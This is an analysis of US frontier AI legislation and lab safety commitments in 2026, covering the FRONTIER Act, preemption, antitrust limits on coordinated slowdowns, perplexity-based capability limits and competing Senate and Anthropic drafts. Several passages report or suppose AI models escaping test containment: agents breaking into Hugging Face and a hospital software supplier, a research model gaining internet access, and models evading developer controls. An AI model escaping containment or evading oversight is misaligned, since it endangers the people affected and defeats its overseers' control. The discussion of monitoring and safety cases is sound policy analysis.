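Before the final order, courts could hear only constitutional challenges. An official could therefore stop a company from using its main product for six weeks, and that official's own department would run the hearing. To limit abuse, the bill requires the secretary to send each order to Congress within three days and bars a second provisional order on the same facts. Restricting court review seems a reasonable tradeoff in real emergencies, since a judge who didn't yet know the evidence could otherwise put a dangerous model back online.

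Violating an order would carry a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day. A company with $25 billion in annual revenue takes in about $68 million a day, so it could treat the fine as an expense. A person who wilfully violates an order could also get up to 10 years in prison, which is a stronger deterrent. An order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not escape it by renaming the model.

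The bill would make this process the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. It might have limited the administration's improvised restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models that June, although officials could still use export controls if they gave a different reason, such as foreign access.

An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary has no duty to act on the referral. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that only the very large developers have an IVO, while the emergency power covers every frontier developer. It also objects that Commerce would have no investigative authority. That is mostly right for the other developers but somewhat overstated for the very large ones, because officials could order an extra assessment after an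 incident and demand the unredacted report and supporting material.

### One model under the bill and under the blueprint

Suppose a company the size of OpenAI starts training a new model in 2030, when every part of the system is working. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO already has access to the company's records. In its latest report, the IVO recommended better isolation for hacking tests, and it accepted the company's plan to improve them. Staff start using an early version of the model, and the company includes the risks in its quarterly summary to Commerce.

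During a hacking test, copies of the model get onto the internet and break into a firm that supplies software to hospitals. Staff realise this on a Monday morning, so Commerce must have a report by Thursday morning. Officials order an extra assessment, and the IVO withdraws its earlier conclusion and finds that the copies could soon shut down hospital systems across several states. It refers the matter to the secretary, who suspends the model's internal use and further training the same day. The company must comply before it can contest the suspension.

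The secretary would not have this power if the facts were less alarming. The real July break-in exposed some private data, and to suspend the models involved, an official would have had to show that something far worse was about to happen. If the hospital supplier had lost only a few files, the company could fix its test environment, publish its report on the model and release the model without any government body having tested it.

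Under OpenAI's blueprint, a certified private assessor would also have looked at the company's security and its monitoring of internal use. But the company would probably not have had to report the break-in, since the June rules covered incidents with deployed models. Lehane's September addition would entitle the hospital supplier to written notice. CAISI would then test the finished model before release. It might find that the model tends to escape test environments and advise the company to wait. The company would have to publish the finding and its response, but could release the model anyway. If the hospitals were in danger, the government would need another law or would have to ask the company to stop.

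The bill is stricter than the blueprint in an emergency but less strict before an ordinary release. Congress could combine them fairly easily by having CAISI test models before release and letting the secretary rely on the results when issuing an order. OpenAI wrote that CAISI should not "approve or block deployments", and it still wouldn't, because the secretary would hold that power. Developers also wouldn't need permission to release a model, a requirement Altman had called disastrous in 2025. It was unclear in September whether OpenAI would accept a suspension power on those terms.

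### What Lehane endorsed on 15 September

Lehane announced the endorsement at a roundtable with lawmakers in Washington. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that he supported "parts" of the bill and identifies one of them, the requirement for outside assessment of the largest developers.

Two brief Chinese reports are more specific. 新浪财经's *OpenAI支持国会两党AI安全法案，首次赞成强制引入第三方* (2026) identifies the provision on independent verification organisations (IVOs) and reports that Lehane told a sponsor OpenAI "can support" it. 金融界's *OpenAI支持美众议院两党AI安全提案关键条款* (2026) adds that Lehane and the sponsor had met on Capitol Hill the day before and discussed the IVOs. The second report is machine-written from other outlets' data, so it is weak evidence by itself, but the accounts agree. None of the accounts mentions support for the emergency power, the fines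 or the preemption clause.

CBS called this the first time that OpenAI had backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment, and contrasted it with the company's earlier support for state laws. That is true of bills in Congress, but OpenAI had already supported the idea. Its June blueprint called for federal requirements for both yearly audits and technical assessments, and Lehane had repeated his preference for federal technical assessments six days earlier. The change was that OpenAI accepted a version somebody else had written, in which Commerce would license the assessors instead of CAISI certifying them.

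The endorsement therefore had some value, but OpenAI gave up little by making it. Lehane chose a provision that closely resembled his own proposal and did not mention the one that would have taken a decision away from the company. OpenAI also remained open to other options. The day before, Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that the company was most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that those talks would let the industry police itself.

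The House text was also not final. In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the six sponsors, wanted to add rules on how developers contain their models, because of the Hugging Face break-in. Defense One (2026) reported that the sponsors planned to work on changes in September. Lehane endorsed only one provision, which avoided committing OpenAI to whatever the sponsors added.

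### The case for the bill

King argues that Congress shouldn't write today's safety tests into a statute because they will soon be outdated. Under the FRONTIER Act, IVOs would choose the methods, Commerce would approve them, and both could change them without a new law. King traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic for "regulatory markets", in which the government sets goals and licensed private regulators compete to meet them.

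He also likes the tiers. Assessing whether a framework is good takes much more work than a compliance audit, so the bill requires that assessment only for the companies that pose the greatest risk and can most easily pay for it.

King is less convincing on competition between verifiers. He expects it to reward good ones because no developer wants a verifier that is slow or incompetent. But the developer chooses the IVO, and might well prefer one that is easy to satisfy. King answers that Commerce can revoke the licence of an IVO that does shoddy work, and the bill tells Commerce to do so if models that the IVO approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards. Commerce would need an office with enough experts to notice, though. A lenient IVO would also have little to fear from the courts, because the bill shields licensed IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for death or serious injury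 that they caused through wilful misconduct.

Several critics of the June draft changed their minds. King quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode calling the new bill "meaningfully better". Bullock, who had thought the draft would do more harm than good, called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Both had objected to the draft's preemption, which the sponsors narrowed in the new bill.

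### Which state laws would lapse

The bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and incident reporting. It doesn't name any state law, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws it targets. The clause would displace those laws' requirements for frameworks, model reports and incident reports, as well as Illinois's audit requirement.

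California's protection for employees who report dangers would probably survive, because it doesn't fall into any of the three areas. States could also keep general laws that don't single out AI developers, rules on how people and businesses use AI, and laws protecting children. Most of what OpenAI endorsed in California on 9 September should therefore survive.

The clause's scope is less certain than the summary suggests. King describes the clause as covering "new" state laws, in which case SB 53 might stay in force. But the bill also stops states from "enforcing" such obligations, which only makes sense for laws that already exist or that a state passes in defiance of the ban. The sponsors' intention is clear enough from the summary, but a court would start with the text. Congress could settle the question by naming the laws.

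OpenAI had asked for broader preemption than the House bill provides, since its blueprint would probably also have displaced a state ban on dangerous releases like the one in SB 1047. The House bill does not expressly forbid such a ban, because the ban isn't a disclosure, audit or reporting rule, but a company could still argue in court that it conflicts with federal law.

### Objections to the preemption clause

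ARI mainly objects that the preemption would take effect immediately, while the market for verifiers would take years to build. The deadlines in the July text support this objection. If the president had signed that text on 31 December 2026, the state duties would have lapsed that day. Commerce would have had until the end of June 2027 to open its channel for incident reports, and large developers would have had until the end of that year to publish their frameworks. The duty to hire an IVO would have begun a year after Commerce licensed the first IVO able to take on a client, so probably in late 2028 or later.

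The IVOs' late start matters less, since none of the three state laws requires that kind of assessment. The more serious gap would be in 2027, when California and New York could no longer enforce their rules on frameworks and incidents and most of the federal replacements would not yet apply. Khan had warned of this gap in June.

ARI also worries that judges might apply the clause to ordinary safety laws for patients and consumers. The part on incident reporting does look too broad. Its heading refers to frontier AI, but it covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whether or not the model is advanced or the risk catastrophic. A state law requiring developers of diagnostic software to report dangerous errors could be vulnerable if it applied specifically to AI.

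The preemption also has no end date. In the June draft, the preemption and the main federal duties would have expired after three years, so Congress would have had to reconsider them together. *Congress moves at tech pace* raises a worse possibility. If a court struck down the rules on published reports, for example because they compel companies to speak, the ban on state laws could remain with nothing to replace those rules, because the bill doesn't tie the preemption to the new federal duties. One sentence making the preemption depend on those duties would prevent this.

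The sponsors also dropped the draft's whistleblower protections, which OpenAI's blueprint had included. Under the bill, any member of the public could confidentially report a critical safety incident to Commerce, so ARI overstates the effect when it writes that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. But the bill would not stop a company from firing an employee who made such a report.

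## OpenAI's steps to slow development without a law

The FRONTIER Act would have no force until Congress passed it, but Lehane had also promised in his September post that OpenAI would work with other laboratories on voluntary standards "now, with or without government support". Any standard that limited the pace of development might break antitrust law, because it would be an agreement among competitors to slow down.

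### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

By 14 September OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether a coordinated slowdown could violate antitrust law, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law*. The Sherman Act of 1890, the main federal antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Agreements among rivals to limit output are among the most suspect, because customers get less and usually pay more. If an agreement does nothing else, courts tend to condemn it without asking whether the companies had good reasons.

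If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to postpone their next models by six months, their customers would wait longer for better products, and none of the three would lose business to the others over the delay. The legal risk comes from the agreement, since any of them could lawfully decide on its own to wait six months.

A safety motive is not a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The laboratories could present their agreement as a safety standard, since courts usually weigh the benefits of industry standards against the harm to competition. This approach would probably work better for a rule like "no training without a working monitor" than for "no new models before June".

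According to an analysis in Lawfare, the mere perception that enforcers might act can deter cautious companies from cooperating on safety. The usual sources of reassurance don't help much, according to another analysis in Just Security, because the government's general guidelines on collaboration between competitors are no longer in force, and an advisory opinion from the Federal Trade Commission or a review by the Justice Department often takes months. That delay is a serious obstacle if one laboratory urgently needs to discuss a newly discovered danger with another, but less of one for a long-term agreement to slow down, which would take months to negotiate anyway.

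Congress could pass a waiver, which would exempt a slowdown agreement from antitrust law, or a safe harbour, which would list the kinds of cooperation that are legal. A narrow safe harbour might let companies share test results and agree on safeguards, but not discuss prices or release dates. Only a statute could fully protect the companies, because private parties as well as the government can sue under the Sherman Act, and private parties can recover three times their losses. Neither measure would require any company to slow down.

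On 21 September the Associated Press reported an antitrust suit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). The plaintiffs would have to prove an agreement, and public support for the same idea from several chief executives is not normally enough to do so.

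The Trump administration called AI companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes the exemption as broad, which goes further than the question Abdullahi attributes to OpenAI. The criticism has some force, because a broad exemption could let the leading companies stop competing with one another. But a limit on the most capable models would bind those companies first and give challengers time to catch up, so it would be a poor way to keep challengers out.

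### Altman's promise not to wait

Altman had backed Dario Amodei's call to "pace the frontier" on 12 September. Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver, but two days later Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for "an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin, though he would welcome a federal framework with consistent safety requirements. Constantin (2026) reports the post in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t wait for Congress to slow down AI*.

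Altman also wrote that pacing does not mean stopping. The laboratories had already settled on "pacing" as a shared term, which Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called "more anodyne". The word is vague and could mean anything from a delayed release to a long halt in training. A company could truthfully say it was pacing itself even if its models were improving faster than the year before.

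The most concrete part of the post was about safety cases, which are written, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated step. Altman said older company rulebooks, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, had focused mainly on releasing finished models and did not cover development. OpenAI was now writing safety cases before training runs that it expected to "significantly increase capability".

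For a training run in which agents practise hacking, for example, a safety case might claim that the agents cannot reach the internet. The evidence could include the network design, attempts by staff to break out, and tests of how quickly monitoring detects an escape. Whoever writes the safety case has to state its assumptions before the run begins. In July, the assumption that each agent would work alone and offline was wrong on both counts. But a safety case's value depends on the judgment of the person who decides whether to accept it, and that person works for OpenAI, which wants to train the model.

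### The pause from 20 September to 1 October

Six days after Altman's post, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's November paper *Managing frontier AI risk*. The model's run may have begun before OpenAI introduced safety cases. If the run did have a safety case, its argument about containment was wrong or incomplete.

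This was OpenAI's second pause in about two months. On 18 August the company had announced a two-week pause in some of its training, which Fortune (2026) described as the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of development over safety concerns. Fortune linked that pause to the Preparedness Framework, which committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached the "critical" level, as Astra had. So the voluntary commitment had some effect, even though OpenAI was free to rewrite it.

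Axios reported that Anthropic responded to the August pause by saying its own guardrails prevented the misaligned behaviour that might make a pause necessary. That claim was somewhat overconfident, because Anthropic had disclosed three break-ins by its own models less than three weeks earlier, even if a configuration mistake had helped to cause them.

The controls OpenAI described in November are more substantial than the pauses. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The first review matters more for recursive self-improvement.

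The switch takes 35 seconds, but only after someone gives the order. In July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert nine days after an agent found Hugging Face's credentials, so faster detection would have helped far more than a faster switch.

### Limits measured by perplexity

OpenAI's controls bind only OpenAI, but on 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that all frontier laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman presented human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it.

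They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. If the model gave probability p_i to the token that came next at position i, its average loss over N tokens is L = −(1/N) Σ ln p_i, and its perplexity is e^L. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives it one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so an upper limit on capability would be a lower limit on perplexity.

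Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the technical case eight days earlier. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that modern AI methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores, although they gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's progress. Altman called this the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while and linked it to the voluntary commitments that laboratories had signed at the White House.

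Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman's proposal did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that crossed it. They did write that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. By that criterion, it might need to be quite close to the capabilities of existing models, since Pachocki warned in September that monitoring was becoming less effective.

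In Pachocki's version, as Jared Kaplan of Anthropic describes it, each laboratory would adopt common limits individually. This is safer under antitrust law than the agreement Altman and Brockman wanted, but a court might still infer an agreement if rivals announced the same limit in the same week.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's pretraining scores in return and offered to work on shared measures. He considers the loss an excellent research tool, but raises three objections to using it as a limit:

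- it misses much of what makes models capable, because it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code;
- a laboratory could easily game it;
- it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's own figures support the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although they came out almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period, including reasoning models. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was partly due to measurement error. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that OpenAI had tested the models on only a small amount of text kept out of training.

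Laboratories could game the measure partly because they divide text into tokens differently. A model that splits words into shorter pieces makes more predictions, many of them easy, so its perplexity per token looks better. Measuring loss per character would fix that. It would be harder to stop a laboratory from moving some text training to a later stage and no longer calling it pretraining.

The third objection is the most worrying for safety. If a limit made pretraining less useful, companies would spend more of their money on reinforcement learning, which is more likely than pretraining to teach models to cheat. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, so it can also reward cheating that nobody notices.

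A limit could still be useful despite these objections. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that when perplexity stays the same, open-weight reasoning models improve about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The estimate uses an index that combines many benchmarks. If that result holds for OpenAI and its rivals, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, and companies facing a limit would put more effort into other methods, so the real effect would probably be smaller. Even slowing progress by a quarter would do more than pacing had visibly achieved by early December.

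Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both use that number to define a frontier model. Anthropic would remain a frontier developer as long as it had trained one larger model, but the duty to report on each new frontier model might not apply to some of its best ones. Perplexity might therefore be more useful for deciding which models a law covers than for deciding when development must stop. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes also prefers perplexity to computing power as a measure, because much of the recent acceleration came from using computing power more efficiently.

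### What an outsider could check or enforce

| Step | Evidence available to outsiders | What a statute could add |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses in training | OpenAI's announcements | Inspection of computing records; conditions for starting and ending a pause |
| Safety cases | OpenAI's statement that it writes them | A duty to file them, and someone outside the company to judge them |
| Reviews before staff use and release | OpenAI's description | An outside reviewer who could refuse |
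| Halt system | The 35-second figure | Unannounced drills |
| Perplexity limits | Scores that each company measured itself | A common secret test text and a penalty for crossing the limit |

Outsiders could not have confirmed the September pause from the public record. A data centre uses electricity whether it is training a new model or serving customers, and a company can stop one training run while continuing another. Employees would know, but a law would have to protect them if they spoke up.

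California could enforce some of these promises, but probably not the most important ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law, applies its risk process to models deployed outside the company. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks from models getting around oversight. Under that wording, California's attorney general could not sue OpenAI simply for skipping a safety case before training. But SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so OpenAI would take a bigger risk by falsely claiming to have written a safety case than by openly abandoning the practice.

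OpenAI could also voluntarily give more outsiders access. By early December it was starting a pilot towards "embedded evaluations" with Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, according to a notice on the page for Apollo's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Apollo could learn much more from this than the public learns from an announcement, but OpenAI could end the pilot.

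The FRONTIER Act would make some of this access compulsory, since a licensed verifier could read any safety cases that OpenAI wrote. But the bill as introduced does not require safety cases or set a capability limit. The internet access that led OpenAI to pause in September also might well not have justified an emergency order. Congress would have to add OpenAI's voluntary steps to the bill to make them binding.

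A limit set by Congress would also largely solve the antitrust problem, since a company that obeys a law is not making an agreement with its rivals. It would bind American companies that did not want to slow down, but not Chinese companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that American laboratories and policymakers feared losing the lead to China if only the United States slowed down. Altman asked the UN Security Council in September for frontier standards shared between countries, but no such standards limited how capable a Chinese model could become.

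## What Congress did between September and early December 2026

Congress had not passed the rules by 6 December 2026, almost three months after OpenAI asked for them. In that time, the pending bills had become much stricter, and some went well beyond OpenAI's request.

### The September sitting

Expectations for AI safety legislation fell within a week. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported for Semafor in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. By 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) called the window for action before the November elections "essentially shut" in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*.

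In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) reported dozens of AI bills in the two chambers, including some meant to help the industry grow. Committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal still pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The bill would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control. Hawley was glad that the administration was already doing some of this informally, but wanted a law to make sure it continued.

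John Kennedy, the Louisiana Republican whose question had prompted Altman's licensing proposal in 2023, had a narrower bill that would require an AI "kill switch" controlled by companies, not the government. He planned to ask for unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill quickly unless a member objects. He told Everett and Gold that a broader AI bill would be impossible before the elections and probably in the lame-duck session. A House bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would also require a kill switch but let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Either switch would share the main weakness of OpenAI's own halt system, which is that someone has to notice a problem before using it.

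Senators said that Kennedy's AI kill switch bill, Hawley's bill and Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence were not advancing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

Republican leaders did not agree that Congress needed to act. House Speaker Mike Johnson said fears that AI would wipe out humanity were overstated and that the companies "can self-police", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He also warned that the country would lose its lead over China if it imposed a moratorium on AI development. That warning did not address OpenAI's request, which was for testing and incident reporting rather than a moratorium.

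In the Senate, John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, did not expect any AI proposal to reach a vote in the short time available. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day. Thom Tillis, who was retiring, took the risks more seriously but wanted the industry to work out its own rules first, some of which Congress could then write into law.

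Outside groups asked for more than OpenAI had. On 16 September, ARI (2026) and a coalition that ranged from Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders. They wanted the government, not the companies, to set binding safety standards, and they wanted mandatory independent evaluations before a company uses a model internally or releases it. They also opposed replacing strong state laws with a weaker federal standard. More than a week later, *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) reported that lawmakers still agreed on little about what to do.

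### The Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks

The Senate bill with the most powerful sponsors was still under negotiation. John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had published no text, but Rozen of Reuters learned some of the terms from two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises them:

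- developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, meaning they must design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks;
- the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court;
- the federal law would override state AI laws.

The duty of care resembles the one in SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed in 2024. The negotiators were still discussing how much power the government would have, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

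Rozen reported in mid-September, citing sources, that OpenAI was more supportive of the talks in Cruz's committee than of the other efforts in Congress. If the sources were right, the company was encouraging a bill that might contain the veto it had resisted in June. OpenAI could have supported the talks without accepting the veto, since they also offered the preemption its blueprint had requested and a chance to influence the rest of the bill.

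Before the August recess, Cruz had cancelled a markup (a session at which a committee amends and votes on a bill) to concentrate on child safety. In September he said his committee was working hard on a possible AI markup, but wondered, "do we get bipartisan agreement?" Bipartisan agreement mattered because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, but Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the negotiations. She opposed a light-touch approach, and opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak.

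In October Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for legislation and executive action on catastrophic risks and other harms from AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). She and the committee's chairman were now working on separate plans.

Thune said the bill was the "right approach" but that he would have to see whether it got "any traction". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer on 4 December, counted three serious frontier AI bills in Congress, and Thune's was not among them. The talks had probably not produced a public text by then.

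### Which department, and which committees

The sponsors also disagreed about which department should handle AI safety. The FRONTIER Act gave the job to the Commerce Department, Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department, and Lieu and Moran gave shutdown powers to Homeland Security. Sanders and Casar wanted a new Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. They unveiled their bill, which would permanently ban superintelligence, on 23 September (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

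Different congressional committees oversee these departments, so the choice of department would also affect how much influence each committee had over AI. Even the FRONTIER Act, which relied on a single department, had gone to two House committees. A committee can delay a bill for months by not scheduling a markup, and with only weeks left in the session, a disagreement between chairs alone could have stopped a bill.

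The rivalry also involved a serious argument about which department should be in charge. Lori Trahan, the Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted the Commerce Department to lead so that the work would be "out in the open", not "buried inside the national security apparatus". Lehane had objected in June when Trump's order gave the leading role to security agencies. An energy or security department would be better at classified work, such as testing whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon, but outsiders would probably see less of the results.

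By December the sponsors of all three main bills had settled on the Commerce Department. This ended one disagreement among supporters of regulation, but they still disagreed with the White House.

### President Trump's opposition

Trump had called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy" on social media. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and added, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!"

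Trump was partly right about the government's existing power over AI companies. His administration had used export controls to keep two Anthropic models off the market in June, and computer crime laws also apply to these companies. But neither export controls nor computer crime laws require a company to test a model, report an accident or let an outsider check its safeguards, all of which OpenAI wanted Congress to require.

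The president's opposition mattered more than any single senator's because he could veto a bill. It also gave Republicans in Congress a reason not to spend time on a bill he might reject.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Johnson said on 15 September that he and Trump were "summoning" the leaders of AI companies to the White House. On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president. An executive order of the same day told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as their term for all AI, without changing the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The accord is therefore not specifically about AI that outperforms people, despite its name.

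The accord is a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December, SI Force, the White House task force that handles it, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to do this and to form internal safety teams by the same date, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

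A company may therefore have to choose its auditor a month before it knows those standards. It could hire a firm that is good at checking paperwork and then find that the standards require experts who can attack a model's safeguards.

The accord overlaps with OpenAI's request on outside checks but does much less. Lehane wanted duties that Congress could enforce, but a company that breaks a voluntary commitment faces no fine. An administration can put pressure on the company or ignore the breach. A federal law would also cover any laboratory that reached the frontier, including one that had refused to sign the accord or did not exist in September. The December deadlines also omit Lehane's other requests, such as written notice to the victims of a break-in and compulsory monitoring for misalignment.

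The accord can put auditors in place sooner than a statute could have, even if Congress had passed one in September. If the companies meet the deadline, each will have an auditor at the start of 2027, a year before Illinois's audit requirement begins. But the accord OpenAI signed is voluntary, so it does not resolve the company's own objection that voluntary arrangements are not enough.

The accord also helped opponents of legislation. A senator who wanted to avoid a vote could now say that the companies had already agreed to audits. If the audits went badly, supporters of a law would have better evidence, but only after this Congress ended.

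### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had meanwhile written its own bill. Company representatives had quietly shown the confidential draft to lawmakers before Politico published it on 16 October. Anthropic confirmed the draft was genuine and said it represented policies the company had advocated since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

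The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess each laboratory periodically. The laboratories could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

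To stop the company, the Commerce Department would then have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, and the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could issue the order first and the company could go to court later.

Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Like July's FRONTIER Act, it would preempt the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, but it would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that the judge would have to consider the harm that blocking a model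 would do to the developer, its users and the public. The draft included no instruction to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

A judge would probably consider that harm anyway, since the whole case would be about it. The more serious problem is how long a case would take. If a model were about to help someone release a pathogen, the department would have to prepare its evidence, file it and persuade a judge with no particular knowledge of AI, all while the model kept running. Courts can act within hours in an emergency, but usually on simpler facts.

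After the export controls in June, Anthropic had a good reason to want a judge involved. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thought Anthropic feared the government enforcing rules against it more than the government being unable to enforce rules against everyone. Requiring the government to get a court order within, say, 72 hours of an emergency suspension would have protected the company from arbitrary treatment without leaving a dangerous model in use.

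The rules for evaluators are harder to defend, because evaluators could certify themselves and the Commerce Department could not set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. OpenAI's June blueprint was stricter about evaluators, because CAISI would have certified them. But Anthropic's draft included a power to block models, which OpenAI had not proposed.

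Hashim says the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in three areas: companies' security, containment failures and the risks of automated AI research. All three correspond to events or warnings from the summer. He still considers the draft inexcusably rigid, because Congress would have to pass a new law to strengthen any of it.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it, which Stanciuc (2026) also reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections. The episode made it harder for lawmakers to treat a company's bill as the ambitious option, even one from the company best known for safety.

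### The November elections

Democrats won both chambers by wide margins on 3 November and will take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) said AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But the industry's campaign groups did poorly, and groups that support AI safety did well. The newsletter said strong AI legislation was much more likely as a result, although a bill would still need Trump's signature.

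The result gave Democrats less reason to accept preemption or weak standards in exchange for a quick law during the lame-duck session, because they knew they would have more influence over the text within two months. Republicans who wanted a light federal law had more reason to act quickly, but Thune would have needed Democratic votes to pass one in the Senate.

Waiting was risky for Democrats too. Trump would still be president in 2027 and might veto a stricter bill, and AI was advancing quickly. Trahan argued in a December article for Transformer that Democrats could not wait until 2028 to deliver the guardrails voters wanted. In the same series, Moran urged Republicans to address voters' worries with safeguards that still let the country move fast.

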